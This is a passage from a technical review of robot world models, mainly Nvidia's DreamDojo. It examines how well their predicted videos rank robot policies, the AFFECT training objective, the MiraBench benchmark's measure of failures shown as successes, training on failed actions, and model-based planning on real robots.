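Among the models without AFFECT, DreamDojo has the highest correlation on two robots and the second highest on ALOHA-2, so its low figures are at least partly due to a test that was hard for every model. But at a correlation of 0.468, the predicted rates explain only 22 percent of the variance in the real rates, which is too little to choose a policy by.

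Picture quality was again a poor predictor of the correlation. DreamDojo's PSNR over long rollouts was higher on ALOHA-2 (24.20 dB) than on the DROID arm (18.53 dB), but its correlation was lower on ALOHA-2.

### How AFFECT trains a world model

A gripper that comes down a centimetre to the left may push a cube away instead of grasping it. Ideally, a world model would learn such differences from pairs of runs that start in exactly the same state and differ slightly in their actions. Real robots can't easily provide these, because nobody can put every object back in precisely the same place. AFFECT gets the information from many unpaired runs instead:

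1. A person controls the robot and plays freely with a few objects, without a set task. For the real robots, the researchers recorded about 100 minutes of this.
2. They train a policy on the recordings and let it play by itself. People step in only when the robot can't recover, for example when an object has left the workspace.
3. Software adds random noise to the policy's commands and records exactly how much it added. The noise changes smoothly over time, since independent noise at every step would only make the arm jitter. The gripper's commands stay unchanged. Failed grasps and collisions remain in the data, which came to 10 hours for the UR5e and 5 hours for each real robot.
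4. The researchers cut the recordings into short clips, 1.2 seconds long on the DROID arm. For each clip, they calculate simple measures of the noise, such as whether it pushed a joint forwards or backwards overall, and simple measures of how the picture changed.
5. They calculate how strongly each noise measure goes together with each picture measure in the real clips, and do the same for clips the world model generates from the same starting frames and actions. Training reduces the difference between the two.

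The extra loss is

L = Σ over i, j of ( E[ g(i) · (φ(j) − φ̂(j)) ] / s(i, j) )²

Here g(i) is a noise measure with its expected value subtracted, φ(j) is a picture measure of the real clip, and φ̂(j) is the same measure of the generated clip. E is the average over clips, and s(i, j) is a constant that keeps any one pair from dominating. For the DROID arm, there are 16 noise measures and 54 picture measures, or 864 pairs.

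Suppose a push of one unit moves a cube by β centimetres in reality and β̂ centimetres in the model. The corresponding term of the loss is proportional to (β − β̂)². This term is the same size for a model that ignores the push (β̂ = 0) as for one that doubles its effect (β̂ = 2β), and four times as large for a model that moves the cube the same distance in the wrong direction (β̂ = −β). Errors that don't depend on the noise, such as a table drawn too dark, cancel out because g(i) averages zero in any given scene.

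Because the method compares averages over many clips, a model that reacts too strongly in some scenes and too weakly in others can still have a low loss. The picture measures may also depend more on the arm than on the object, in which case training mainly improves the arm's movement.

To test whether the link between noise and outcome matters, the researchers trained a version of Cosmos 3 with the noise measures shuffled between episodes. PSNR fell from 23.43 to 21.80 dB, whereas AFFECT with unshuffled measures raised it to 24.12 dB. They did not repeat the policy evaluation with the shuffled version.

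AFFECT raised the correlation in all six combinations of world model and robot. If AFFECT had no effect and the tests were independent, all six would improve by chance about once in 64 tries. The individual correlations are much less certain. The researchers used four checkpoints and two tasks for each robot, so each correlation is presumably based on eight points. On that assumption, the 95 percent confidence interval for DreamDojo on the DROID arm runs from −0.35 to 0.88 without AFFECT and from 0.19 to 0.96 with it. DreamDojo with AFFECT also did somewhat better at choosing actions in planning tests.

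### How both results can be right

Nobody has varied the differences between the fruit-packing and AFFECT tests one at a time, so what follows is partly inference.

| | Fruit packing | AFFECT study |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Checkpoints of one GR00T N1.5 policy | Four checkpoints per robot, from different kinds of policy |
| Tasks | One | Two per robot |
| Robot data for the world model | Recordings of the same task | 5 to 10 hours of free play with added noise |
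| Trials per checkpoint | 20 scenes with up to five fruits each | 12 episodes |
| Scoring by people | Number of fruits in the bag | Success or failure |

The number of trials alone could explain much of the gap. Suppose the world model is perfect and the checkpoints' true success rates average 30 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The success rates measured on the robot and in the model would still contain random error. If V is the variance of the true rates and e² is the variance of the error in each measured rate, the expected correlation is roughly V / (V + e²).

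With 100 fruits per checkpoint, the standard error is about 4.6 points, and the expected r is 400 / (400 + 21), or 0.95. With 12 episodes per success rate, the standard error is about 13 points and the expected r drops to 0.70, so even a perfect world model would probably have scored well below 0.995 in the AFFECT study. The calculation is rough, because fruits in the same scene are not independent and the two runs share a starting image, but it suggests that 0.995 was partly luck and that a repeat of the fruit-packing test would give a slightly lower figure.

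Checkpoints of a single policy are also easier to rank than policies of different designs. Early checkpoints may hardly pick up anything while later ones fill the bag, and a wide range of success rates raises r. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that r becomes unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. Checkpoints from one training run probably also move in similar ways, so the world model would make similar errors on all of them. Policies of different designs may approach an object differently, and the world model may overestimate one policy's success rate and underestimate another's.

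Combining tasks can have the same effect. Two policies might have real success rates of 30 and 50 percent on each of two tasks, while the world model predicts 50 and 70 percent on one task and 10 and 30 percent on the other. Then r is 1 within each task but only 0.45 across all four points. DreamDojo's r was close to this on two of the robots, although AFFECT does not report separate correlations for each task. Combining an easy task with a hard one can instead raise r, if the world model gets the difference in difficulty right.

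The training data probably favoured the fruit-packing test too. DreamDojo had trained on recordings of the same task as the policy, so it had many examples of what the policy was meant to do. In the AFFECT study, it had only a few hours of undirected play on a robot that was new to it. AFFECT does show that training matters, since adding the new objective raised the correlation while the policies and tasks stayed the same.

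People judged the videos in both studies, but by different rules. Counting fruits gives partial credit, so one missed grasp changes a run's score by 20 points, compared with 100 for a yes-or-no label. The AFFECT evaluators also accepted a predicted success only if the object and its surroundings stayed visible throughout, so a fault in the picture could make a success count as a failure.

A developer who wants to compare checkpoints of one policy on a task with plenty of recordings can expect a useful ranking, because Nvidia's team worked under much the same conditions. The AFFECT results are the better guide for policies of different designs, or for a robot with only a few hours of data.

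### Newer world models built to test policies

Several groups have since reported high correlations with more varied policies or tasks than Nvidia's team used.

| World model | Compared with | Policies and tasks | Source of the actions | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Real AgiBot robot | One policy's checkpoints, one task | Policy, from predicted frames (probably) | 0.995 |
| ProWorld | Real Cobot robot | Three policies, four tasks | Policy, from predicted frames | 0.95 |
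| HF-WM | Real robots | Six policies, 90 matched sessions | Recorded on the robot | 0.983 |
| PrimeSim | LIBERO simulator | Eight policies, ten tasks | Policy, from predicted frames | 0.99 |

ProWorld is probably the most convincing of these as a replacement for the robot. For *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 200 real runs, about 17 for each combination of policy and task. They also ran the same policies in two other world models, where the correlation was 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for Ctrl-World. They compared DreamDojo with ProWorld only on video quality.

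Wang and colleagues also tried to stop the model from turning failures into successes. In a simulator, they replayed successful grasps with the arm moved slightly off target, so that the gripper missed, and made these failures 10 percent of the final training data. The inflation in success rates shrank considerably, although the correlation r, which is a poor measure of inflation, rose only from 0.93 to 0.95. The fitted line went from S = 0.76R + 18.41 to S = 0.82R + 10.53, with both rates in percent. A policy that succeeds 10 percent of the time on the robot would score 26 percent on the old line and 19 percent on the new one.

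HF-WM has the advantage of having been checked against real-robot results for six policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took the policies from RoboArena, a public ranking based on real-robot tests, and used the same 90 sessions for each. GPT-5 judged the predicted videos. The predicted success rates differed from the real ones by 2.41 points on average, and MMRV was 0.002. The only ranking error was a predicted tie between two policies that were one success apart on the robot.

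But HF-WM received the actions that each policy had sent to the real robot. The policy never reacted to predicted frames, so errors in them could not change its actions. The test shows that HF-WM predicts the outcome of known actions well. A developer who used it this way would have to run every policy on the robot first, and would already know which runs had succeeded.

Like DreamDojo, HF-WM learns partly from human video, but it receives the actions as a moving skeleton drawn from the camera's viewpoint. Tu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on altered actions that have no real video, rewarding predictions that followed the action and looked physically plausible. This raised PSNR on real failed runs from 25.49 to 25.83 dB. They give no correlation for the model without this training, so it is unclear whether the training contributed to the 0.983 correlation.

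PrimeSim estimated every policy's success rate to within 7 points of the true rate, with an average gap of 2.8 points. The comparison was with a physics simulator, so it leaves out the camera noise, worn grippers and changing light of a real laboratory.

### The limit of a single camera

DreamDojo predicts only one camera view, which is a problem for policies that also use a camera on each wrist. The wrist cameras show whether the fingers are on either side of an object when the hand blocks the main view. Policies often also read the robot's joint positions, which DreamDojo doesn't predict.

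This is presumably why Nvidia's team built a special version of GR00T N1.5 for the fruit-packing test. A developer with a multi-camera policy would also have to build a reduced version, and the ranking of its checkpoints might not apply to the full policy. If a policy relies on its wrist camera for the final centimetres of a grasp, removing that camera changes the part of the task where small errors matter most.

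Wang and colleagues designed ProWorld to remove both limits. It predicts all the camera views together and labels each part of the picture with its time and camera, so the model can match views from the same moment. When they tiled the views into one large picture instead, PSNR fell from 22.60 to 17.95 dB, so an existing model needs more than a wider input image to handle several cameras well.

ProWorld also predicts where the joints end up, which can differ from the positions the policy commanded. If a gripper closes on a bottle, its fingers stop at the glass even though the command was to close fully. If the policy received its own command back as the joint position, the reading would be the same as for an empty gripper.

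DreamDojo may be adaptable to several cameras. On TriWorldBench, a test of three-camera robot video, Wang and colleagues report a total score of 51.72 for DreamDojo and 53.68 for ProWorld. Three other models scored 42.35 or below. DreamDojo matched ProWorld on the quality of interactions with objects, but scored 16.61 to ProWorld's 30.39 on the accuracy of the robot's path. The benchmark supplies the actions in advance, so it doesn't test whether a multi-camera policy could work inside DreamDojo.

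## Whether failed actions are shown as failures

Policies under development fail often, and the inflated success rates in the fruit-packing test suggest that DreamDojo shows some of those failures as successes.

MiraBench, which researchers at Peking University published in May 2026, measures optimism bias, the error of showing failed actions as successes. The researchers altered successful action sequences so that the task should fail, then checked whether the predicted outcome changed. The DreamDojo models post-trained on the GR-1 usually predicted the same outcome after the change.

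### How the test works

Each case starts with a camera image and the actions of a successful GR-1 demonstration, a⁺. The team alters these to get a second sequence, a⁻, and runs the model on both from the same image. This gives two videos, v⁺ and v⁻. If they end the same way, the model has optimism bias in that case. The score, called failure preservation, is the percentage of cases without it:

failure preservation = 100 × (cases where v⁻ ends differently from v⁺) / (all cases)

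There are six alterations. Every task gets the first two in the table and one of the others.

| Alteration | What it does to the commands | Expected failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grip | Halves the left-hand commands after 40% of the run | The object slips |
| Early release | Cuts the left-hand commands to 2% of their value from 40% to 80% of the run | The object falls on the way |
| Carry slip | Moves the left-hand commands forward by a quarter of the run | The hand opens before the arm arrives |
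| Contact oscillation | Shakes both arms through three cycles | The hand gets no stable grasp |
| Wrist tilt | Turns the joints of both wrists by 0.8 radians, about 46 degrees | The hand meets the object at the wrong angle |
| Approach overshoot | Enlarges the left-arm commands by 30% | The hand misses the object |

InternVL3-78B, an AI model that processes images, compares the two videos at seven moments in the last fifth of the run. It labels a moment "Same" if it finds the object in the same general place in both videos. If at least four of the seven labels are "Same", the case counts as biased.

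Some models in the benchmark take text instead of robot commands. For these, the team writes a sentence describing the failure, saying, for example, that a robot lets go of an apple before it reaches the crate.

### Why demonstrations teach a model to expect success

Because demonstrations nearly always succeed, a model trained on them has few examples of an object slipping out of the hand.

Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training data matters in *PlayWorld*. They let a robot arm play with objects by itself for up to eight hours at a time. One AI model proposed tasks and a policy attempted them, often clumsily. They then trained the same video model on either six hours of human demonstrations or six hours of this play. Play data helped most with the events that demonstrations lack. Compared with demonstrations, it reduced LPIPS (lower is better) from 0.080 to 0.066 on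 missed grasps and from 0.090 to 0.078 on slips, but only from 0.084 to 0.082 on successful runs.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) supports the same explanation. It proposes that world models go wrong mainly where the training data has few examples of a situation and action, and reports that sampling that accounts for this reduces the errors. Neither project used DreamDojo.

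DreamDojo's human videos may not provide enough examples of failure. They show a wide range of actions, but people succeed at most of what they do in a kitchen or shop.

### What the scores were

The table compares the DreamDojo models, before and after post-training on the GR-1, with several other models. Cosmos-GR1 is a version of Cosmos-Predict2.5 that MiraBench's team trained on GR-1 recordings. Wan 2.1 and Wan 2.2 are general video models that take text instructions. The first column of results is the percentage of tasks that the robot in the predicted video completes when the actions or instructions are unaltered.

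| Model | Tasks completed | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B, before post-training | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo 2B, after post-training | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo 14B, before post-training | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo 14B, after post-training | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | 68.0 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | 54.0 | 15.4 |
| Wan 2.2 5B | 92.0 | 56.4 |
| Wan 2.1 14B | 58.0 | 87.2 |

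After post-training, both DreamDojo models complete 92 percent of tasks with normal actions. When the actions are altered, the outcome stays the same in 77 percent of cases for the 2B model and 87 percent for the 14B model. Cosmos-GR1 does about as badly, so the problem is not specific to DreamDojo.

MiraBench concludes that post-training on successes improved DreamDojo's ability to carry out tasks but weakened its ability to show failure. The 2B model's drop from 48.7 to 23.1 seems to support this, but the score before post-training is hard to interpret because DreamDojo hadn't yet learned the GR-1's joint commands. Changing commands that a model can't interpret may alter the video for no physical reason, and the benchmark counts any such change as a failure shown correctly.

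Before post-training, the 14B model completed only 18 percent of tasks, yet the benchmark recorded optimism bias in 87 percent of cases. Most of the unaltered videos can't have shown a success, so most of these cases were probably two similar videos of a robot failing. Calling this optimism is misleading because it is insensitivity to actions, a distinction Xu and colleagues also draw. After post-training, nearly all the unaltered videos show success, so an unchanged ending usually means a false success.

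A high score can also be misleading, because a model that can't complete a task even with normal actions has no success to repeat when the actions change. MiraBench's appendix describes a Wan 2.1 example in which the unaltered video already fails. But this can't account for all of Wan 2.1's lead, since Cosmos-GR1 14B completes about as many tasks and scores 15.4.

The text instructions probably raise scores, because a sentence saying that the robot drops the apple states the outcome, which DreamDojo has to work out from finger positions. Cosmos-GR1 14B's score doubled to 30.8 when it received text instead of commands. Wan 2.1's score of 87.2 therefore doesn't show that it would be a better simulator for testing policies, especially as it can't take a policy's commands in the form used here.

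### Physics and unfamiliar tasks

DreamDojo did better than Cosmos-GR1 on MiraBench's physics tests. Two of the tests use InternVL3-78B to compare frames half a video apart. They check whether the handled object keeps its shape, material, size and colour, and whether it is still the same object after being hidden. The third test uses software to track a falling or sliding object and check whether its acceleration is physically plausible. All scores run from 0 to 100.

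| Model | Object stays consistent | Object survives being hidden | Physical rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B, after post-training | 43.3 | 64.0 | 25.5 |
| DreamDojo 14B, after post-training | 53.0 | 68.3 | 22.7 |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | 30.5 | 51.0 | 17.0 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | 30.3 | 53.7 | 14.0 |

DreamDojo's two scores for physical rules are the highest of the 12 models in the benchmark, though still low. These scores and the higher rate of completed tasks suggest that human video helps.

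However, Cosmos-GR1 had far less robot training. The benchmark tested it after 6,000 steps, or about 384,000 clips for the 2B model and 96,000 for the 14B model. The DreamDojo checkpoints had 50,000 steps. At Nvidia's default of 512 clips per step, that is 25.6 million clips, 67 times as many as the 2B Cosmos-GR1 and 267 times as many as the 14B. The team trained Cosmos-GR1 for 2,000 more steps without consistent improvement, but that covers only a small part of the difference.

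People who watched DreamDojo's videos found many faults. In a pilot with 30 GR-1 episodes, average consistency was 24.2 percent for the 2B model and 42.0 percent for the 14B model. The gap between the models was smaller in the appendix, where people rated 30 videos per model on 16 points. On average, 43.5 percent of the 2B model's ratings and 42.1 percent of the 14B model's were for clear or severe violations. The larger model kept shapes and backgrounds more stable, but its videos more often showed movement in objects that should have stayed still.

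Both models were weakest where objects touch or cover each other. Solid objects passed through one another in about 70 percent of the videos. In one video from the 14B model, a dark cloth briefly disappeared behind the robot's arms, and a steel kettle, a yellow plate and what looked like a tomato appeared in its place. The direction of motion was rarely wrong.

Falling objects were difficult as well. People graded 89 of the 14B model's videos of bottles and fruit or vegetables in free fall. None received the top grade, and nearly a third received the lowest. In 60 percent of the videos, the object seemed to float or didn't speed up properly.

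The 92 percent completion rate also applies only to familiar GR-1 tasks. MiraBench reports a generalisation score of 42.6 for both post-trained DreamDojo models, calculated as

G = 100 · e^(−Δ/100)

where Δ is the drop in completion rate from familiar to unfamiliar tasks, in percentage points. A score of 42.6 means a drop of 85.3 points, so the models completed only about 7 percent of the unfamiliar tasks. Cosmos-GR1 14B started from 54 percent and completed about 20 percent.

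### How far the scores can be trusted

The failure scores rest on few cases. Of the 12 scores, 11 match a whole number of cases out of 39, and the other, 17.5, matches 7 out of 40. If those are the case counts, the post-trained 2B model changed the outcome in 9 cases and the 14B model in 5. The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, at about 13 to 38 percent for the 2B model and 6 to 27 percent for the 14B model, so the results don't establish that the larger model is more biased. MiraBench's published settings of nine tasks, two episodes each and three alterations would give 54 cases, which doesn't fit the scores.

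The gap between human judgements and the automatic score is much larger for optimism bias. Human judges in the pilot found it in only 15.0 percent of the 14B model's cases, while the automatic score implies 87 percent.

Errors by the automatic judge can't explain this gap. On the 14B model's videos, it recognised 88.8 percent of the cases people labelled as biased and 80.0 percent of those they labelled as unbiased. If the true bias rate were 15 percent, the judge would have reported about 30 percent. These accuracy figures also imply that people labelled about 80 percent of the 14B videos in the judge's test set as biased. Another appendix table gives the bias rates from human labels for the same model by alteration: 73 percent for weak grip, 78 percent for early release, 93 percent for contact oscillation, 92 percent for overshoot and 40 percent for wrist tilt. The 15.0 percent figure is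 the outlier and may come from a stricter definition or different videos.

For the 2B model, people and the software judge roughly agree. People found at least mild bias in 83.3 percent of 30 videos, compared with 77 percent for the judge. People also said the altered run still showed the task succeeding in 60.0 percent of cases, which is a better estimate of how often the 2B model would mislead a developer in such cases.

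The automatic judge may be less accurate than MiraBench reports. It agreed with people on 87.8 percent of 294 labelled videos, but always answering "biased" would have scored about 72 percent. *Optimism Bias World Model Benchmark* (2026), a public dataset page that appears to describe the same 420 annotations, lists a best score of 0.598, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. That score comes from a set-up with more frames, so it may belong to an earlier version of the judge.

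Other parts of MiraBench contradict each other:

- Cosmos-GR1 2B completes 68 percent of tasks in the main results and 40 percent in an appendix table.
- People found optimism bias in 3.4 percent of Wan 2.1's 29 videos, or one video. The results by alteration give 20 percent for weak grip and 30 percent for early release, under the same definition.
- People judged that DreamDojo 14B completed 56.4 percent of 110 GR-1 episodes, compared with 92 percent in the automatic results.
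- One passage limits the evaluation to the first 13 frames, about a second of robot time, while the completion results are for full episodes. If the bias test used only 13 frames, a released object might not have had time to fall.

The test also assumes that every altered sequence would fail on a real robot. MiraBench's team calls failure guaranteed but didn't run the sequences to check. Xu and colleagues adapted the six alterations for a simulated robot arm and ran 1,680 altered sequences at five strengths, and 1,196 still succeeded. At a strength of 0.6, close to MiraBench's 0.5, weak grip and early release each caused failure about 70 percent of the time, but approach overshoot caused it in only 6 of 56 runs. On a real Franka arm picking up a cup, 107 of 140 altered runs failed, and all the successful runs were ones with wrist tilt.

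Neither result applies directly to the GR-1, which has two arms and many-jointed hands. Three of MiraBench's alterations change only the left hand, and a fourth changes only the left arm. If the robot uses its right hand for a task, the altered run should still succeed, and the benchmark would count a correct prediction of success as biased.

Despite these problems, it is reasonable to rely on the main finding that post-trained DreamDojo often shows success when a grasp should fail. Even if 30 percent of the altered sequences would really have succeeded, at least 57 percentage points of the 14B model's 87 percent would still be errors. The exact rates, the difference between the two model sizes and the claim that post-training caused the problem are much less certain.

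### Training on failures

The policy recordings that Gao and colleagues propose adding to the training data would include failures and near misses, but the team did not test the idea. The best evidence on training with failures comes from Xu and colleagues, who repaired two other world models, Cosmos Policy and Ctrl-World, with a method called CureWM:

1. They take successful demonstrations and alter the actions in MiraBench's six ways, at several strengths. The actions before the alteration stay the same.
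2. They run every altered sequence in a simulator or on a real robot and record whether it succeeds.
3. They train the released model further on the failures, the altered runs that still succeeded, and its original data. The network and its training objective don't change.

Without the successes, a model could learn that any unusual movement fails. In the simulator, the added data consisted of only 242 failures and 580 successes.

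Cosmos Policy predicts video and a value, a number that is higher when it predicts that the task will succeed. Before the repair, it gave a value above 0.5 to 79.6 percent of 484 failed sequences that were not in the added data. After the repair, that share was 30.2 percent, and in three repeats of the training it was 37.6 to 43.0 percent.

Optimism can fall simply because all the values are lower, so Xu and colleagues also measured how well the values separated successes from failures. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. It rose from 0.495, which is no better than guessing, to 0.743. The share of successes that the model misclassified as failures also rose, from 31 to 38 percent.

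Two results from Xu and colleagues show that measuring optimism alone can mislead. On one group of long tasks, Cosmos Policy rated only 2.5 percent of failures as likely successes, but it also mistook over 99 percent of successes for failures. In another experiment, they labelled every altered run as a failure without checking the outcome. Optimism on the training failures fell to 10.3 percent, lower than with the correct labels, but the model also gave very low values to successful actions. MiraBench's failure score has the same weakness because it doesn't test whether a model correctly shows an altered run that succeeds.

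DreamDojo produces only video, and video predictions were harder to correct than value predictions. In tests on 231 of the failures, correction reduced the share of Cosmos Policy's predicted endings that looked more like the success than the failure only from 55.8 to 45.0 percent. For Ctrl-World in simulation, the number of such endings fell from 8 to 6 in 10 held-out cases, which could be due to chance.

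The results on the real Franka arm were better. Xu and colleagues trained Ctrl-World on 90 failed cup runs, 24 altered runs that succeeded and 31 normal ones. In two tests with 15 failing sequences each, the number of predictions that looked like successes fell from 27 of 30 to 10. Three people judged the videos from the first test without knowing which model had made each one. By majority, they saw a success in 8 of the 15 videos from the model before this training and in none of the 15 from the model after it.

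Policy recordings, which Gao and colleagues propose as a source of failures, may be less efficient than altered demonstrations. Xu and colleagues compared training on 140 failures from a policy with training on 140 from altered demonstrations, keeping the successful runs and the amount of training the same. The average gap in value between successful and failing actions was 0.014 with the policy's failures and 0.124 with the altered demonstrations, possibly because an altered demonstration matches a success until things go wrong, so the model can learn what made the difference. But the two sets also covered different kinds of failure, and the test used failures from altered demonstrations, which favoured training on altered demonstrations.

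Training the model on failed actions doesn't reliably help with other kinds of failure or other tasks. When Xu and colleagues left wrist tilt out of the added data, the share of wrist-tilt failures that the model showed as successes rose from 57.6 to 69.7 percent in one of two test groups. Training on cup failures did not clearly help with picking up a cube. A developer would probably need to add several kinds of failure for each new task.

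The evidence for DreamDojo is indirect. Chen and colleagues trained DreamDojo on non-expert actions but didn't measure whether it showed failures correctly. The free play in the AFFECT study included failed grasps, but the study didn't include a version trained without them, so we can't tell from it whether they helped. Wang and colleagues reduced inflated success rates with simulated missed grasps, but in ProWorld, not DreamDojo.

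A DreamDojo user could try CureWM's recipe, because Nvidia released the post-training code and the recipe needs no change to the model. It would mainly require robot time, since someone has to run each altered sequence and check the result, as Xu and colleagues did 140 times for the cup task alone.

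## Choosing a real robot's next action

A policy normally proposes one sequence of actions and the robot carries it out. With a world model, the robot can compare the likely results of several sequences before it moves. Roboticists call this model-based planning, and it works as a loop:

1. One or more policies take the current camera image and propose several short action sequences.
2. The world model predicts a video for each proposal.
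3. Another network, called a value model, scores each video.
4. The robot carries out the proposal with the best score. It then takes a new image, and the loop starts again.

If o is the current image, a(k) is proposal number k, W is the world model and V is the value model, the robot carries out proposal

k* = argmax over k of V( W(o, a(k)) )

Choosing a robot's next action is in some ways easier for DreamDojo than evaluating a policy. Each prediction starts from a real image and covers only a second or two, so errors don't build up over dozens of rounds. The scores also only need to rank the proposals correctly, so an error that raises every score equally doesn't affect the choice.

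But the proposals for a given moment may differ by only a centimetre or two, so the robot in DreamDojo's predictions has to follow its commands closely. Optimism bias is also a problem, because if DreamDojo shows every proposal ending in a successful grasp, the planner is choosing more or less at random.

### Nvidia's fruit-packing test

Gao and colleagues tried planning on the real AgiBot robot in 10 fruit-packing scenes. Five checkpoints from a policy's training each generated candidate actions, and the distilled 2B model predicted all five videos in one batch. The team tested two groups of checkpoints, one that varied widely in performance and one made up mostly of converged checkpoints, which further training had stopped changing much.

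The value model estimates how long the robot still needs to finish its current subtask, such as picking up a pear. It takes clips of four frames. DINOv2, an image-recognition network from Meta, turns each frame into a list of features, and a smaller network combines the four lists into one estimate. The team trained only the smaller network. The training recordings came with a written label for each subtask, so the correct answer was the number of time steps until the next label began, divided by the length of the longest subtask in the data. This value is near 0 when the subtask is almost finished.

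A predicted video contains many overlapping clips, each starting one frame after the last. The planner averages the clips' values from the start of the video to the lowest point before the values begin to rise, then picks the proposal with the lowest average. It leaves out later clips because the value jumps when one subtask ends and the next begins. If they were included, a proposal that finished the subtask could have a higher average than one that didn't.

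The following made-up example has four proposals and five clips per video.

| What the predicted video shows | Value of each clip | Average up to the low point |
|---|---|---|
| The hand moves slowly towards the pear | 0.40, 0.37, 0.34, 0.31, 0.28 | 0.34 |
| The hand grasps the pear and starts the next subtask | 0.40, 0.22, 0.04, 0.90, 0.86 | 0.22 |
| The hand drifts away from the pear | 0.40, 0.43, 0.46, 0.49, 0.52 | 0.40 |
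| The hand reaches the pear but knocks it away | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.30 |

The robot would carry out the quick grasp, which has the lowest average. If no checkpoint had proposed it, the robot would have knocked the pear away, because that action's average of 0.30 is lower than the slow approach's 0.34. The rule treats any rise in the value as the start of a new subtask, so it can ignore a setback that follows a good start. Gao and colleagues do not discuss this case, and how often it occurs would depend on how the trained value model responds to a video of such a setback.

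### What the 17 percent means

In the more varied group, planning improved the success rate "by 17% over the best model checkpoint" and nearly doubled it compared with picking a proposal at random each time. The increase was smaller with the mostly converged checkpoints, though Gao and colleagues describe it as still nearly twofold.

The wording is unclear about whether 17 percent means percentage points or a relative gain. If the best checkpoint packed 40 percent of the fruit, planning would raise that to 57 percent if the gain is in percentage points, or to about 47 percent if it is relative.

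Ten scenes is also a small sample for measuring a gain of either 7 or 17 points. If each scene had five fruits, as in the policy evaluation test, each success rate is based on 50 fruits. When success rates are around 40 percent, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 10 points. A 17-point gain would then be fairly good evidence that planning helps, but a 7-point gain could easily be chance.

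The comparison with the best checkpoint is more useful than the one with random choice, because a developer would otherwise put the best checkpoint on the robot. Random choice is easy to beat because it uses weak checkpoints as often as strong ones, and it may also make the robot start towards the pear with one checkpoint and turn to the mango with the next. This switching could explain why planning nearly doubled the success rate even with converged checkpoints, which should all be about equally good on their own.

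### Why the proposals have to differ

If all five checkpoints propose the same movement, the planner has nothing to choose from. A rough formula shows how much variety and accuracy matter. Suppose the proposals' true chances of success follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the planner's scores have a correlation r with those chances. Then the expected gain over a random choice is

gain ≈ c · r · s

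where c is the average height of the best of N random draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.16 for five proposals. If s is 20 points and r is 0.5, planning gains about 12 points. If s is only 5 points, the gain falls to 3. Adding proposals helps less, since c rises only to 1.42 with eight.

The formula fits the smaller gain that Gao and colleagues found with converged checkpoints. They suggest that policies with different designs would help more, because they would probably make different mistakes. This matters because even a perfect planner can beat the best single checkpoint only if another checkpoint sometimes proposes a better action.

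### How long the robot has to wait

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that planning adds delay, but don't say how much. At the distilled model's measured speed on an H100, predicting 12 frames takes about 1.1 seconds. Five predictions take between 1.1 and 5.6 seconds on one chip, depending on how much of its capacity each one uses. Scoring the videos adds to this time.

Twelve actions last 1.2 seconds, so a robot that stops to plan before each sequence would stand still at least about half the time. These pauses are tolerable when packing fruit but would rule out catching something or working beside a moving conveyor belt.

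### The same method on two other robots

The paper on the AFFECT training objective repeated the experiment with two robots from its policy evaluation tests: the simulated UR5e arm and the real ALOHA-2 arms. Five checkpoints proposed actions, and DreamDojo predicted 24 frames for each proposal. The value model resembled Nvidia's but estimated the probability that the task would succeed, so the recordings didn't need subtask labels.

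On five pick-and-place tasks with the UR5e, *Learning What Actions Change* reports these success rates:

| How the robot chose its actions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| At random from the five proposals | 46.7% |
| With plain DreamDojo | 60.0% |
| With DreamDojo trained with AFFECT | 68.3% |

Plain DreamDojo scored 13.3 points higher than random choice, and AFFECT added another 8.3 points. When an ALOHA-2 robot had to open a bin and throw away two items, AFFECT raised average success by 8.4 points over plain DreamDojo.

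The UR5e results support planning more strongly than they support AFFECT. The three rates match 28, 36 and 41 successes in 60 trials, which would be 12 per task. If that is the number of trials, plain DreamDojo's gain over random choice is about one and a half standard errors, and AFFECT's gain over plain DreamDojo is slightly less than one. The gap of 21.7 points between random choice and DreamDojo with AFFECT is about two and a half standard errors, so it is much less likely to be chance. The similar gain on ALOHA-2 makes it more plausible that AFFECT helps.

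These checkpoints all came from a single training run, as a developer's checkpoints usually would. The UR5e policies also received the positions of the arm and objects directly from the simulator, while policies on real robots have to work them out from camera images.

### Predicting only at critical moments

Planning before every action wastes time when the robot is moving through empty space. *DreamAvoid* (2026), from the University of Hong Kong, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Northwestern University, restricts planning to moments when a small error can ruin the task, such as the last second or two before a plug meets its socket. Otherwise, the robot follows its policy.

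The researchers first checked whether DreamDojo's videos help to predict failure. They took π0.5, a general robot policy from Physical Intelligence, trained it further on 100 human demonstrations, and recorded 40 of its attempts to plug in a charger. Eighteen attempts succeeded and 22 failed. For each attempt, they took the images leading up to the critical moment and the next 1.6 seconds of planned actions, and asked Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash whether the attempt would fail.

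Gemini received the actions as text listing joint positions, as text listing gripper positions, or as a DreamDojo video of their predicted result.

| Form of the actions | Accuracy | Failures recognised | Successes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint positions as text | 57.5% | 22 of 22 | 1 of 18 |
| Gripper positions as text | 67.5% | 20 of 22 | 7 of 18 |
| DreamDojo video | 80.0% | 16 of 22 | 16 of 18 |

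When given joint positions, Gemini predicted failure almost every time. Always answering "failure" would have been right in 55 percent of cases, so the joint positions were almost no help. With DreamDojo's videos, Gemini recognised nearly all the successes but missed 6 of the 22 failures. Because there were only 40 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy with the videos is wide, from 65 to 90 percent.

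DreamDojo did much better here than on MiraBench's test of optimism bias, perhaps partly because the failures here were a policy's real failures instead of altered demonstrations. The plug may already have been visibly out of line a second before contact. That can't fully explain the result, because Gemini had the same starting images in the text versions and still couldn't tell most successes from failures.

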